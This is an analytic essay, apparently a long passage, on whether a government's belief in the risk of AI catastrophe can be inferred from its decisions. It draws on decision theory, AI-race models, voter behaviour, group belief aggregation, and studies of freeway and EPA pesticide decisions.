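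To separate the credence from L, the observer needs decisions in which the government knows the probability. Road safety is one source, since agencies count road deaths every year. If the government will pay up to $10 million to prevent one expected road death, and the AI catastrophe in question would kill 20 million people, the same rate makes L $200 trillion. The credence is then between 0.25% and 2.5%. But if the government uses a rate of only $1 million for deaths it considers speculative, L is $20 trillion and the credence is ten times higher. Road spending therefore identifies the belief only if the government values both kinds of death equally, which the observer cannot learn from the road budget.

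Choices with known odds may add little in practice, even when they identify utility in theory. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tested this with simulated choosers. The chance that a chooser picks an option rises with its expected utility, and one number measures how reliably the chooser picks the best option. Helzner drew beliefs, utilities and reliability at random, generated choices from them, and tried to recover all three from the choices alone.

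The 90% intervals were reliable, containing the true value in 45 of 50 simulated runs. The intervals for beliefs and utilities were wide, because a change in one could offset a change in the other and leave the expected utilities almost the same. Helzner then added choices between lotteries with stated odds, which don't depend on beliefs. In principle, these choices are enough to determine the utilities if the lotteries are varied enough. But with the total number of choices held fixed, including them narrowed the utility intervals by less than 1%.

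These figures depend on the simulated design, and Helzner leaves open whether more informative lotteries would do better. The paper also applies the model to insurance and gambling decisions by two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to illustrate the measure of reliability. A government makes few comparable decisions about AI, and almost never with stated odds, so an observer who relies on those decisions alone should expect even less precision. The lower limit also no longer holds if the government accepted the $10 billion measure by accident or because a powerful senator wanted it.

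A government might not maximise expected utility or assign a single probability to each event. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* shows that under many decision rules for such cases, choices can often determine both beliefs and utilities, even when utility depends on the state. An observer could use this result only after establishing that the government follows one of these rules.

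The table lists where an observer might find separate evidence on p, L, C and e.

| Evidence about a government | Bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential forecasts written before the decision | p | Whether the people who decided believed them |
| Public statements about the danger | p, weakly | What officials gain by saying so |
| Money set aside for recovery from an AI disaster | p is above zero | How far above zero, and anything about extinction |
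| Answers about the most it would pay to cut a known risk | L | Whether it would really pay that much |
| Spending on hazards with measured frequencies, such as floods and road accidents | L | Whether it values deaths from AI at the same rate |
| Budget estimates and assessments of ground lost to rivals | C | Costs that nobody wrote down, such as lost political support |
| A change of decision when a rival accepts the same limits | C and e | Whether the limits became cheaper, more effective or both |
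| Trials of a measure, and internal advice on whether it would work | e | Whether the people who decided accepted the advice |
| Several accepted and refused measures, with C and e known | p × L | How to divide the product between p and L |

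## How a government can expect danger and still not act

A government that puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5% would act on the starting figures of the earlier example (a measure that removes 20% of the risk, a harm valued at $200 trillion and a cost of $1 trillion), because the expected benefit is $2 trillion. With the same 5% estimate, it would refuse if it valued the harm at less than $100 trillion, expected the measure to remove less than 10% of the risk, or put the cost above $2 trillion. Officials can reach any of these figures by ordinary reasoning.

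### Whose deaths count, and how soon

Suppose the $200 trillion stands for 20 million deaths at $10 million each. If 8 million of the dead would be the government's own citizens and it counts only their deaths, L falls to $80 trillion and the expected benefit to $0.8 trillion. The government refuses to act, though it agrees with its critics about every fact.

A government that counts only harm to its own citizens can leave out most of the harm. In Shulman and Thornley's main calculation, cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point saves at least 181,500 American lives on average, less than 4% of the roughly 5 million lives it saves worldwide. Governments sometimes count harm to foreigners too, as the Biden administration did when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions.

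Discounting has a similar effect. Shulman and Thornley report that the US office that reviews federal regulations tells agencies to discount future costs and benefits at both 3% and 7% a year. If the $200 trillion harm is 11 years away and the government pays for the measure now, the harm is worth about $144 trillion today at 3%, which is enough for the government to act, but only about $95 trillion at 7%, which is not.

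Ignoring future generations weakens the case for preventing catastrophes less than one might expect. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people already alive in 2025. Counting only those people lowers the value of the proposed package from $646 billion to $517 billion, which still exceeds its cost.

Fear of extinction can also weaken the case for preventing it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that extinction risk makes people more impatient, because they have less reason to invest in a future that may not arrive. A simple calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose a government values every year of survival equally, discounts later years at 2%, and faces the same risk of extinction each year. A measure that permanently removes a fifth of that risk is worth this much:

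| Annual risk of extinction | Value of the measure, in years of survival at today's value |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 |
| 2.2% | 2.8 |
| 5% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 1.7 |

A government that puts the annual risk at 5% would pay no more to remove a fifth of it than one that puts the risk at 1%. This holds only if the danger lasts indefinitely. If most of the risk falls in the next few years, removing a fifth of a larger risk is always worth more.

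### What voters reward

A government may care only about harm that would come before the next election. If two-fifths of the risk falls in that period, it counts only $0.8 trillion of benefit and refuses to act. Research on natural disasters suggests that elections discourage prevention, although impatient voters may not be the main reason.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared county results in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, disaster damage and the county's previous vote.

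When disaster relief to a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, and each additional vote cost the government about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar reduced damage by about $7 over the next election cycle and by about $15 in total. Between 1985 and 2004 the government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

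Officials in Washington expected more hurricanes and floods. An observer who inferred their beliefs from the preparedness budget alone would have wrongly concluded that they considered such disasters rare.

The $15 figure is an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra expect the next project to return somewhat less. Relief also did not go to counties at random, since counties received 1.8% more on average for each additional percentage point of the vote the president's party had won there in the previous election. Adjusting for the previous vote reduces the resulting bias but may not remove it.

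Healy and Malhotra also tested why voters behave this way. Short memories don't seem to explain this on their own, because relief in the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years. Voters also ignored preparedness projects even when the government had started and finished them within one presidential term. The kind of payment did seem to matter, since voters rewarded money paid directly to individuals but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. An AI safety measure would protect everyone without paying anyone directly, so by this evidence it would win few votes even if it worked quickly.

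Other researchers are more optimistic about voters. Bechtel and Mannino found that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information or misunderstand its advantages over relief, not because they have never lived through a disaster (WashU, *Preparation versus relief understanding public support for natural disaster spending*, 2021). Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) concluded that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness (2035 Initiative, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*).

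These findings may be compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, since people can approve of flood defences and still vote on other issues. But if legislators do misjudge the public, a government could judge the danger correctly and still refuse a measure because it is wrong about its voters.

### Credit and blame

Voters can easily reward relief because they can see what it did. To reward prevention, they would have to know what would have happened without it. In the example, adopting the measure is a good decision, but 99 times out of 100 the government will have spent $1 trillion without preventing a catastrophe. Even if the measure does prevent one, critics will be able to say that the country was never in danger.

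Shulman and Thornley argue that a safer world is in almost everyone's interest, but anyone who works toward one bears much of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit. They say politicians and regulators have little to gain from promoting safety measures as long as the public knows little about the risks.

Fear of blame can motivate officials when hope of credit does not, but only if somebody survives to blame them. Suppose an official judges every option by its effect on his career. He would lose 1 point by pushing the measure through and 200 points if he were blamed for a catastrophe. If voters would survive the catastrophe, the measure spares him an average loss of 0.05 × 0.20 × 200 = 2 points, so he supports it. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to blame him, so the measure spares him nothing and he would oppose it even if he were certain that extinction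 was coming.

The official resembles the devastated husband, to whom no prize would matter if his wife died. The comparison is inexact because the official presumably wants his family and himself to survive, and few officials care only about their careers. But many decisions within a government depend on who will have to answer for them, which favours preventing disasters that leave survivors to hold officials responsible.

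An observer who compares budgets could misjudge what officials believe. Suppose officials think an AI-assisted attack on the power grid and human extinction are equally likely, and that equally effective measures are available against each. If they spend heavily on protecting the grid and nothing on preventing extinction, the observer might conclude that they consider extinction far less likely. But they might be spending this way because they would face an inquiry after a blackout and not after extinction.

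### A rival that may not slow down

Slowing AI development may do little unless rivals slow down too. Suppose the measure would remove 20% of the risk if a rival country also adopted it, but nothing if the rival pressed ahead. If the government thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival will follow, the measure's expected efficacy is 0.4 × 20% = 8%. The expected benefit falls to $0.8 trillion and the government refuses. It would adopt the measure only if it thought the chance was at least 50%.

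Slowing down alone might also have some effect, good or bad. Let q be the chance that the rival follows. Then

**e = q × (effect if both slow) + (1 − q) × (effect of slowing alone)**

| Effect of slowing alone | Efficacy when q is 40% | Expected benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 5% of the risk | 11% | $1.1tn | Acts |
| None | 8% | $0.8tn | Refuses |
| Adds 5% to the risk | 5% | $0.5tn | Refuses |

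The last row is a real possibility. A leading country that slows down may lose its lead to a less careful one, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) warns that domestic rules on the pace of development can raise global risk.

The government's estimate of q depends on more than the rival's intentions. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that are both better off if both hold back, but each has an incentive to advance in secret, and a race between them remains a stable outcome. An agreement lasts only while each country has time to respond after discovering that the other has cheated, and that time shrinks. So a government may believe that its rival wants a pause and still doubt that the pause would hold.

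A government in this position should offer or accept a conditional deal, even though it refuses to act alone. If it adopts the measure only when the rival does, it pays the $1 trillion only when the measure is worth $2 trillion. The deal is therefore worth 0.4 × ($2 trillion − $1 trillion) = $0.4 trillion. An observer can learn more about the government's credence from its response to a reciprocal, verifiable proposal than from its refusal to slow down by itself.

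### Ground lost to the rival

The cost of acting also depends on whether the rival slows down too. Suppose the government values its lead at $2.5 trillion and thinks there is a 60% chance that, if it slowed down, the rival would not and it would lose that lead. The expected loss is $1.5 trillion, and adding the direct cost of $1 trillion brings C to $2.5 trillion. Even a measure certain to remove 20% of the risk would then fail the test.

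The rival's response weakens the case for the measure by lowering e to 8% and raising C to $2.5 trillion. The government's credence would now have to exceed 2.5 ÷ (0.08 × 200), or 15.6%, before it acted, compared with 2.5% on the original figures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The worry about China that Trump voiced in September 2026 concerns the rival's response.

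Theoretical models disagree about how much the size of the danger matters in a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that countries may race however terrible the catastrophe would be. The reasoning is simplest when the catastrophe is equally likely whichever country wins. A country's expected loss is then p × L whether it races or holds back, because its rival would run the same risk. The losses cancel, so only the prize for being first affects the choice. This is the case where e is zero in the condition for acting. A government that believed this would race at any credence.

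In other models, fear has more influence on what governments do. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a government can regard ruin as worse than geopolitical defeat, and countries may then choose to pause. But the paper also describes *preemption*, in which both countries accept that a race will probably end in ruin and race anyway, because each fears the other's advantage more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing one risk of disaster. In that model, low risk sustains a permanent race and high risk rules one out. If governments behaved like those companies, a race that never ended would be evidence that they thought the risk was low, but it would not be if the race were driven by preemption.

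A slowdown must also achieve something while it lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a company that divides its computing power between customers, more capable AI and safety research. Without safety research, going slower can add danger, because the company runs each risky model for longer before reaching the same capability. Gan's scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The group puts the probability of losing control of AI at 75% if development proceeds at full speed, and estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped.

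Gan asks when a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. Safety research would have to make the most advanced model about 57 times less dangerous, which would take at least 17 months even if the company devoted all its computing power to it. If research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy would let the regulator keep both promises, and nobody has measured how productive it is. An official who accepts the 75% figure could therefore still doubt that a delay short enough to preserve the lead would do much good.

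Gan's results don't justify giving up because of that doubt. Under one policy he examines in detail, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8% if research is productive enough for the policy to keep both promises. In that case, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have gained in the first two years.

### Waiting for better evidence

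A government can also refuse a measure now because it expects to know more later. Suppose that in a year it will learn for certain whether catastrophe is coming, and that the measure would remove 15% of the risk at that point, compared with 20% now. Acting now is worth $2 trillion − $1 trillion = $1 trillion. If the government waits, it pays for the measure only if the danger is real, so waiting is worth 0.05 × (0.15 × $200 trillion − $1 trillion) = $1.45 trillion.

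Waiting is better by $0.45 trillion because it gives the government a 95% chance of never having to spend the $1 trillion, an expected saving of $0.95 trillion. The delayed measure is less effective, but this reduces the expected benefit by only $0.5 trillion. If the delay cut the measure's efficacy to 10%, waiting would be worth 0.05 × ($20 trillion − $1 trillion) = $0.95 trillion, less than the $1 trillion from acting now. The two options are equal when the delayed measure removes 10.5% of the risk.

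| Share of the risk that the delayed measure removes | Value of waiting at a credence of 5% | Credence below which waiting beats acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | $1.75tn | 20% |
| 15% | $1.45tn | 9.1% |
| 10% | $0.95tn | 4.8% |
| 5% | $0.45tn | 3.2% |

If a government refuses to act today but expects to learn the truth in a year and then act with 15% efficacy, its refusal shows only that it puts the probability of danger below 9.1%. An observer who overlooks the option of waiting will conclude that the government puts it at 2.5% at most.

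Some critics of regulation argue for waiting on similar grounds. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes McGinnis's view that regulators should postpone rules aimed at existential risk until they know more, because acting now would hold back technology with extraordinary benefits. The economist Joshua Gans finds that rules applied after harm occurs, particularly liability, work better than advance restrictions in many situations. Liability can also discourage innovation. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that implant patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. The larger difficulty for AI is that nobody could bring a lawsuit after extinction.

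### Waiting to regulate and waiting to build

Economists who study learning about dangerous technology often reach the opposite conclusion about what to postpone. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can keep its old technology or adopt a new one that grows faster but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries that adopted the new technology cannot switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

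An industry should adopt the new technology once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss depends on the chance of a disaster this year, the chance that the industry would be unable to switch back, and the damage that would follow. In one example, society starts with a 20% credence that a disaster will ever come, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. The chance of a disaster in the first year is therefore about 1%. If a disaster came, half of the industries using the technology would be unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, society's credence that one will ever come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

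The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth justifies more caution because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. It also reduces the loss from a short delay, since future output grows almost as fast as people discount it. This result holds only when a disaster would do a lot of damage; if the damage would be small, faster growth speeds up adoption.

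The case for waiting therefore depends on which act is harder to undo. McGinnis treats regulation as the costly commitment and development as the default. Acemoglu and Lensman treat adoption as the commitment, because society may be unable to reverse it. A government that expects a 5% risk could use either argument to justify waiting. It will wait to regulate if it believes that a lead lost to a rival can never be recovered, and it will wait to let a dangerous system spread if it believes that it cannot withdraw the system once people depend on it.

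Acemoglu and Lensman call their results a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting them. In their model, society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many industries adopt the technology. If people learn mainly by using the technology, they learn less when it is held back, and trying it in a few industries may be better. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, so the only loss from delay is the output the country would have gained.

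*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from using a technology and from the passage of time. It considers a regulator who doesn't know what a company knows about the danger, or how far the company's interests differ from society's. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a limit on how much the company can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Going slower keeps open the option of stopping, which matters because the company cannot undo past expansion. A government with a 5% credence in the danger might prefer such a limit to either pausing the technology or not regulating it. The paper's main model has no rival country that could keep going at full speed.

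### Harm that arrives before the evidence

The calculation that favoured waiting assumed that the evidence would arrive in time. Suppose a measure adopted after a year of waiting can't help with any catastrophe that starts during that year. If a quarter of the risk falls in that year, waiting reduces the measure's efficacy from 20% to 15%, and waiting is still the better choice. If half of the risk does, efficacy drops to 10%, and the government should act now. People who expect dangerous AI soon and people who expect it much later can therefore disagree about waiting even when both put the total risk at 5%.

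The evidence may also be incomplete. If the year's research has only an 80% chance of revealing a real danger, waiting is worth 0.8 × $1.45 trillion = $1.16 trillion. If that chance is below about 69%, acting now is better. The first clear sign of danger might even be the catastrophe itself, and waiting would then be worth nothing. Gan's model also allows for later research to be more productive, but a late pause cannot undo the risk that a company has already run.

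Climate policy raises the same conflict. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example in which a planner can cut emissions now or wait to learn how sensitive the climate is. Waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly. Acting now is better if the penalty for irreversible damage is large enough, even though waiting would bring better information. International law also favors early action in principle. Under the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement on the environment, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. That wording largely fails to settle the dispute about AI, because a government that doubts a measure will work or fears its cost will deny that it is cost-effective.

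A government that is waiting for evidence should behave differently from one that doesn't believe in the danger. If a year of research would let the government choose correctly, that research is worth up to $0.45 trillion to it, the difference in value between waiting and acting now. It would also have reason to spend money keeping its options open. If spending $0.1 trillion today on monitoring and emergency powers kept the delayed measure's efficacy at 15% instead of 10%, waiting would be worth $1.35 trillion, more than acting now. So a government that was waiting for evidence would fund safety tests, require companies to report accidents and prepare to intervene. If it does none of these, it either doesn't expect the evidence to come or has other reasons for not acting.

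## Whether a government has one belief to reveal

A cabinet that rejects an AI measure and funds no safety tests may include one minister who thinks the danger is remote, another who thinks it is close but that tests would not help, and a third who would fund the tests if the finance ministry allowed it. Savage's theorem derives one credence for each event from a single chooser's consistent ranking of acts. A group that decides by voting, bargaining or deferring to somebody may have no such ranking, so there may be no single credence behind its decisions.

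### Two ministers who refuse for different reasons

Suppose a science minister and a health minister must decide together on a measure that costs $1 trillion and would cut the probability of catastrophe by 20%. The science minister is fairly alarmed about the probability but values the harm at only $40 trillion. The health minister thinks catastrophe is unlikely but values the harm at ten times that amount.

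| | p | L | p × e × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science minister | 10% | $40tn | $0.8tn | Refuses |
| Health minister | 1% | $400tn | $0.8tn | Refuses |
| Average of the two | 5.5% | $220tn | $2.42tn | Acts |

Both vote no, even though their probabilities and their valuations of the harm each differ by a factor of ten. An observer who valued the harm at $200 trillion would conclude that the cabinet put the probability at 2.5% at most, a quarter of the science minister's figure.

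The averages favour acting because most of the average credence comes from the science minister and most of the average valuation from the health minister. Neither minister holds that combination of views. If the cabinet's belief is the average belief and its values are the average values, it should overrule both of its members.

### Combining beliefs and values

Two ministers can disagree this much without either being unreasonable. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) points out that objective probabilities may not exist for one-off future events, such as hypothetical wars or financial crises in 2060. So a theory of group belief has to allow for different credences, and economists have asked whether any rule could merge them properly.

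Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, looked for a rule that bases a group's beliefs only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when everyone would prefer another, a requirement economists call the *Pareto principle*. They proved that only a dictatorial rule, under which the group copies one member's beliefs, meets all these requirements.

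In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) reached a similar result by requiring the group's ranking of acts to obey Savage's postulates, as each member's does. If the members' beliefs and values are diverse enough, a group that follows every unanimous preference must take its beliefs or its values from a single member. Under a stronger version of the Pareto principle, which also lets one member's preference decide when the others are indifferent, no suitable ranking exists. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* shows that if a group consists of two people who differ in both beliefs and values, it must copy both from the same person.

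A cabinet that tries to avoid this shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose it values every option at the average of what the option is worth to each minister. It will then never overrule them when they agree. But consider how it would bet on the catastrophe, assuming a prize is worth the same to each minister whether or not the catastrophe occurs:

- For a prize of $100 billion in cash, the bet is worth $10 billion to the science minister and $1 billion to the health minister. The average is $5.5 billion, so the cabinet bets as if the probability were 5.5%.
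- For a prize of preventing some other disaster, worth $40 billion to the science minister and $400 billion to the health minister, the bet is worth $4 billion to each. The prize itself is worth $220 billion on average, so the cabinet bets as if the probability were 1.8%.

If the cabinet could choose between betting on the catastrophe and taking a lottery ticket with a known 3% chance of winning, it would bet on the catastrophe when the prize was cash but take the lottery ticket when it was the other prize. Savage's fourth postulate rules out this switch, which the cautious Mr. Smith also made when the size of his prize changed. The cabinet's bets therefore imply no single probability, although each minister's bets do.

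Mongin finds that the contradiction disappears if the group's utility may depend on the state. The averaged valuations can then always be described by some credence and utility, but many different credences fit equally well, so the group is consistent but has no single belief. He then tries to restore a definite probability by asking each person what they would prefer under imagined odds, as Karni and Schmeidler did with the football fan. But the group again has a dictator wherever the members' values differ enough.

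### Agreement for opposed reasons

Since the trouble comes from respecting unanimity, some theorists have asked whether a group should always respect it. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, imagines a poor country deciding whether to accept a free bridge to a rich neighbour. One group of citizens expects the bridge to bring in foreign goods and habits that will sweep away an old way of life, and they want that to happen. The rest expect only a little more convenience, and they support the bridge because they think the old ways will survive. Everyone wants the bridge, but one group must be wrong about what it will do. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* and argues that it gives an outside body no reason to build.

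Such cases are common in theory. Mongin shows that if two people obey Savage's postulates, assign different probabilities to some event, and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, then they agree on infinitely many choices for opposing reasons.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) makes the same point with a duel. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. A duel is worth at least 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each, so both want to fight. But whoever wins, the average value to the two men is (1 − 5) ÷ 2 = −2. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore require a group to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when the members also agree on the probabilities. Under that weaker requirement, the group's beliefs must be a weighted sum of its members' beliefs, and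 its values a weighted sum of theirs.

With equal weights, that gives the averages in the ministers' table, and the cabinet should act against both votes. Gilboa and colleagues credit the decision theorist Howard Raiffa with a similar example from 1968, in which every expert on a panel prefers one option while the average beliefs and values favour another. Raiffa thought the averages were the right guide. Mongin, more cautiously, holds that spurious unanimity does not commit an outsider to the unanimous choice. But Mongin has no rule for deciding between the conflicting reasons, so he does not think it commits the outsider to the opposite choice either.

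Averaging beliefs also causes problems, partly because the average doesn't respond to evidence as a rational person's belief would. The accident that alarmed the two reserve-fund officials would also raise the ministers' credences from 10% and 1% to about 31% and 4%, which average 17.3%. One person who started at their original average of 5.5% would have reached 18.9%. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that under mild conditions a group updates correctly only if it combines its members' values by a weighted sum and their credences by a geometric average. For two members with equal weights, this means multiplying their credences in each state, taking the square root and rescaling the results to sum to one. The ministers' combined credence before the accident is then 3.2% instead of 5.5%. With the average valuation, the measure is worth $1.43 trillion, so the cabinet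 should still act, but the belief attributed to it depends on which formula the observer uses.

The other problem is that the members may know different things. Mongin describes an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then says whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will say odd, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say odd, both drew white balls, so the total is even and their unanimous opinion is wrong.

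The same thing can happen in a cabinet. Suppose two ministers each start with a 1% credence in catastrophe, then see separate pieces of secret evidence, each ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each minister's credence rises to about 9%. If they shared their evidence, and the two pieces were independent, both would arrive at about 50%. It is therefore unclear whether the government's credence is 9% or 50%. Its evidence supports 50%, but nobody in the government holds that credence, and no decision will reflect it until the ministers share what they know.

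### Voting on the reasons

A group can vote on a decision or on the reasons for it, and the two methods can give conflicting results. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) describes three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure against electrocution. Each will support the sacrifice only if they think the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

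| Employee | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

An observer who saw only the unanimous refusal might conclude that the employees were not worried, although two of the three think the danger is serious. The three columns of reasons correspond roughly to credence, efficacy and cost, so a legislature could reject an AI bill in the same way.

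Pettit calls this conflict the *discursive dilemma*. A group can follow its members' votes on each question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent and sometimes adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. He argues that groups with a purpose often have to choose consistency, because new questions depend on positions they took earlier. A group that lets its agreed reasons settle its decisions "collectivizes reason", in his phrase, and he thinks it deserves to count as a subject with a mind of its own.

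Many political bodies never vote on reasons. Pettit acknowledges that members often support a decision on different grounds and never settle which grounds are right. A vote also may not express the voter's preference. Mongin notes that an electorate can choose a president unanimously even though some voters, typically for strategic reasons, voted against the candidate they liked best.

Voting on reasons also gives members a motive to misstate their reasons. If the employees agreed to let the majority's reasons decide, they would give up the pay rise. Employee A could prevent this by voting that the danger is not serious. The company's official view would then be that electrocution is a minor risk, even though two of its three owners thought the danger was serious.

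### When a government can be said to believe something

People nonetheless explain politics by saying what governments want and believe, and this often lets them predict correctly. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List summarises his work with Pettit and says that good social science often requires ascribing such attitudes to groups, although the groups' agency rests on individuals. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they count something as an agent if treating it as one explains and predicts its behaviour better than other approaches do. On this account, we find out what a group believes by looking for the beliefs and desires that best explain its conduct as a whole.

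A group must be organised in a way that lets it form consistent views. *Group Agency* (List and Pettit 2011) discusses four conditions on how a group forms its views: it accepts any combination of opinions from its members, holds consistent views, counts every member equally, and decides every question by the same method. No procedure can meet all four when the questions are logically connected. A group that wants consistent views must relax one of the other conditions, for example by settling some questions first and letting those answers determine the rest.

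Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, instead treats group agency as a fiction. On that view, as on the constructivist view of credences, a government's belief may still help an observer predict votes, but it cannot cause a refusal.

A stable pattern of decisions is one reason to attribute attitudes to a government, but it may be weaker evidence than it seems. The science minister and the health minister both have a p × L of $4 trillion. Like the two invented governments with that product, they will therefore agree on any measure against this catastrophe if they agree on what the measure costs and how well it works. Their cabinet will then behave exactly like one consistent person, although the two ministers hold different credences.

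New evidence could reveal the difference. Suppose an expert panel put the probability of catastrophe at 5%, and both ministers accepted it. The measure would then be worth $0.4 trillion to the science minister and $4 trillion to the health minister, and the cabinet, which had always been unanimous, would split. Attributing a belief to the government is safer if the pattern persists through new evidence, elections and changes of minister, because it then probably reflects something about the institution rather than a coincidence among its current members.

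A formal risk assessment gives better grounds for attributing a belief to a government if the assessment binds the decision. If the law required the cabinet to adopt a scientific agency's estimate and a published value for the harm, and to act whenever p × e × L exceeded C, the estimate would play the role in the government's decisions that a credence plays in a person's. It would then be reasonable to call it the government's belief, even if every minister privately disagreed. An assessment doesn't have this role if ministers may ignore it or if they commission it after making up their minds. Officials can also skew a binding assessment towards the decision they want, as Employee A did with the vote on danger.

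In other cases one official decides. This person is the dictator in the impossibility theorems, and the government's ranking of options is that person's ranking. If the US president alone settles AI policy, an observer can ask what the policy implies about his beliefs even if his administration is divided. The observer must first establish that the president made the decision himself rather than approving a compromise his advisers had reached for their own reasons.

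## Studies that separated belief from stakes in official decisions

Economists have had some success inferring what officials value or believe from their decisions, mostly by studying agencies that repeatedly make the same kind of decision, such as a highway department choosing routes or a pesticide regulator ruling on chemicals. To infer what officials valued, the researchers still had to find out or assume what officials believed, and vice versa.

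### Freeway routes in California

In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden developed a way to use the consequences of an organisation's decisions to infer a rule that it behaves as if it were following. *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (McFadden 1975) set out the theory for a public agency choosing among distinct options. McFadden (1976) applied it to the California Division of Highways' choices of freeway routes, testing what form of cost-benefit calculation the Division seemed to use, how it weighed indirect costs and benefits, and whether politics influenced its choices.

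Suppose a highway agency pays an extra $10 million for a route that spares 50 homes, and later refuses to pay an extra $10 million to spare 30. If it cares only about money and homes, it values sparing a home at $200,000 to $333,000. Real choices often contradict each other, so a researcher looks for the weights on money and homes that make the whole set of choices most probable, and attributes the choices they don't explain to unrecorded factors.

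The weights are correct only if officials expected the consequences that the researcher recorded. If they privately thought a route would destroy half as many homes as the planning documents stated, they valued each home twice as highly as the calculation suggests. This is a small worry for freeways, because anyone can count the houses on a map, but it matters much more when the consequence is a slightly higher chance of cancer.

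### What the EPA would give up to avoid a cancer case

The US Department of Agriculture regulated pesticides until 1970, when the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over. According to Resources for the Future's *An Analysis of EPA Pesticide Regulation*, one reason for the change was a view that the department paid too little attention to environmental and consumer groups. In *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992) checked whether the EPA weighed a pesticide's risks against the benefits of using it, as federal law required.

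The study covered the 19 pesticides that were used on food crops, were known to cause cancer in laboratory animals, and whose special review the EPA completed between 1975 and 1989. The EPA ruled separately on each crop, which gave 245 decisions. It banned 96 of these uses and let the others continue, usually with restrictions such as required protective clothing.

The EPA's documents gave its estimates of each pesticide's lifetime cancer risk to the workers who applied it, the workers who mixed it and the people who ate the food. They also gave growers' expected losses in the first year after a ban. Cropper and colleagues knew that some of these figures measured the wrong thing. For example, the risk estimates left out any risk from whatever farmers would spray instead. They used the figures anyway because these were what officials had when making their decisions.

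That decision separated belief from value. The EPA's documents gave both the cost, C, and the harm that officials expected a ban to prevent, which corresponds to p × e in the condition for acting. The only unknown left was the value of avoiding a cancer case.

Cropper and colleagues estimated how the probability of a ban rose with the risk and fell with the benefits to growers. In their fullest model, $1 million a year in benefits offset an extra lifetime cancer risk of about 99 in a million for the workers who applied a pesticide, or about 5.5 in a million for consumers. The value of a case follows from the number of people exposed:

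| | Workers applying pesticides | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime risk that offsets $1 million a year | 99 in a million | 5.5 in a million |
| People exposed | 10,000 (assumed) | 210 million |
| Years of exposure in a lifetime | 35 | 70 |
| Cancer cases a year at that risk | 0.028 | 16.5 |
| Implied value of avoiding one case | About $35 million | About $60,000 |

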